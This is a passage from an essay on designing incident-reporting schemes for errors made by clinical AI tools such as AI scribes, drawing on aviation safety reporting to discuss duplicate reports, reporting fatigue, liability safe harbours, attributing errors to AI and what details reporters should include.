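Duplicate reports add to the volume. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in a similar scheme for charter airlines, so up to 30 per cent of the reports described an event already on file. Two pilots' accounts of one flight should become a single record. But 50 reports of the same wrong drug name in 50 notes describe separate occurrences. An organisation should group them under one defect and keep the count, because merging them would lose the evidence that the error recurs.

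Fewer reports could then mean either that the defect is disappearing or that people are tired of reporting it. The foundation took the fall in its 2025 total as an encouraging sign, but it also plans to check that "reporting fatigue" isn't responsible. A vendor that says it has corrected an error should likewise test for that error directly instead of waiting to see whether complaints stop.

Legal exposure may be harder to deal with. A doctor who reports correcting the same drug name every week also admits to using a tool with a known fault. If a patient is later harmed, a lawyer could ask why the hospital didn't switch the tool off. *Incident Reporting and Management*, older guidance for hospital risk managers, advises protecting the findings of internal investigations from disclosure in lawsuits. That protects the hospital but may keep the findings from other hospitals that use the same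 device.

Joyce and colleagues want lawmakers to consider safe harbours, which would limit the liability of hospitals that share information about AI errors. The FAA's waiver covers only inadvertent violations, so an exact copy would not cover workarounds, which are deliberate. A safe harbour for workarounds could protect people who promptly report a deliberate departure from procedure, provided it was a reasonable attempt to protect the patient. It should not protect a hospital that files a report and then does nothing for a year, because the scheme would then officially excuse the normalisation of deviance.

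The remaining difficulty is telling whether AI caused an error. A wrong drug name in a note could come from the scribe, the microphone, the hospital's drug list or the doctor's pronunciation. More than a third of ECRI's respondents weren't sure whether they had seen an AI error at all. A scheme that accepted only confirmed AI errors would lose many useful reports. ECRI avoids this by asking for cases in which AI *may* have contributed, though some of these reports will turn out to concern something else, as with the apron procedures at Charlotte.

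Reporters can make the investigation easier without diagnosing the fault by giving the tool's name and version, the input, the output, how often the error happens and how they work around it. They can easily leave out the workaround, as the Lion Air captain did in the maintenance log, because it doesn't feel like part of the fault to someone who has just solved the problem.
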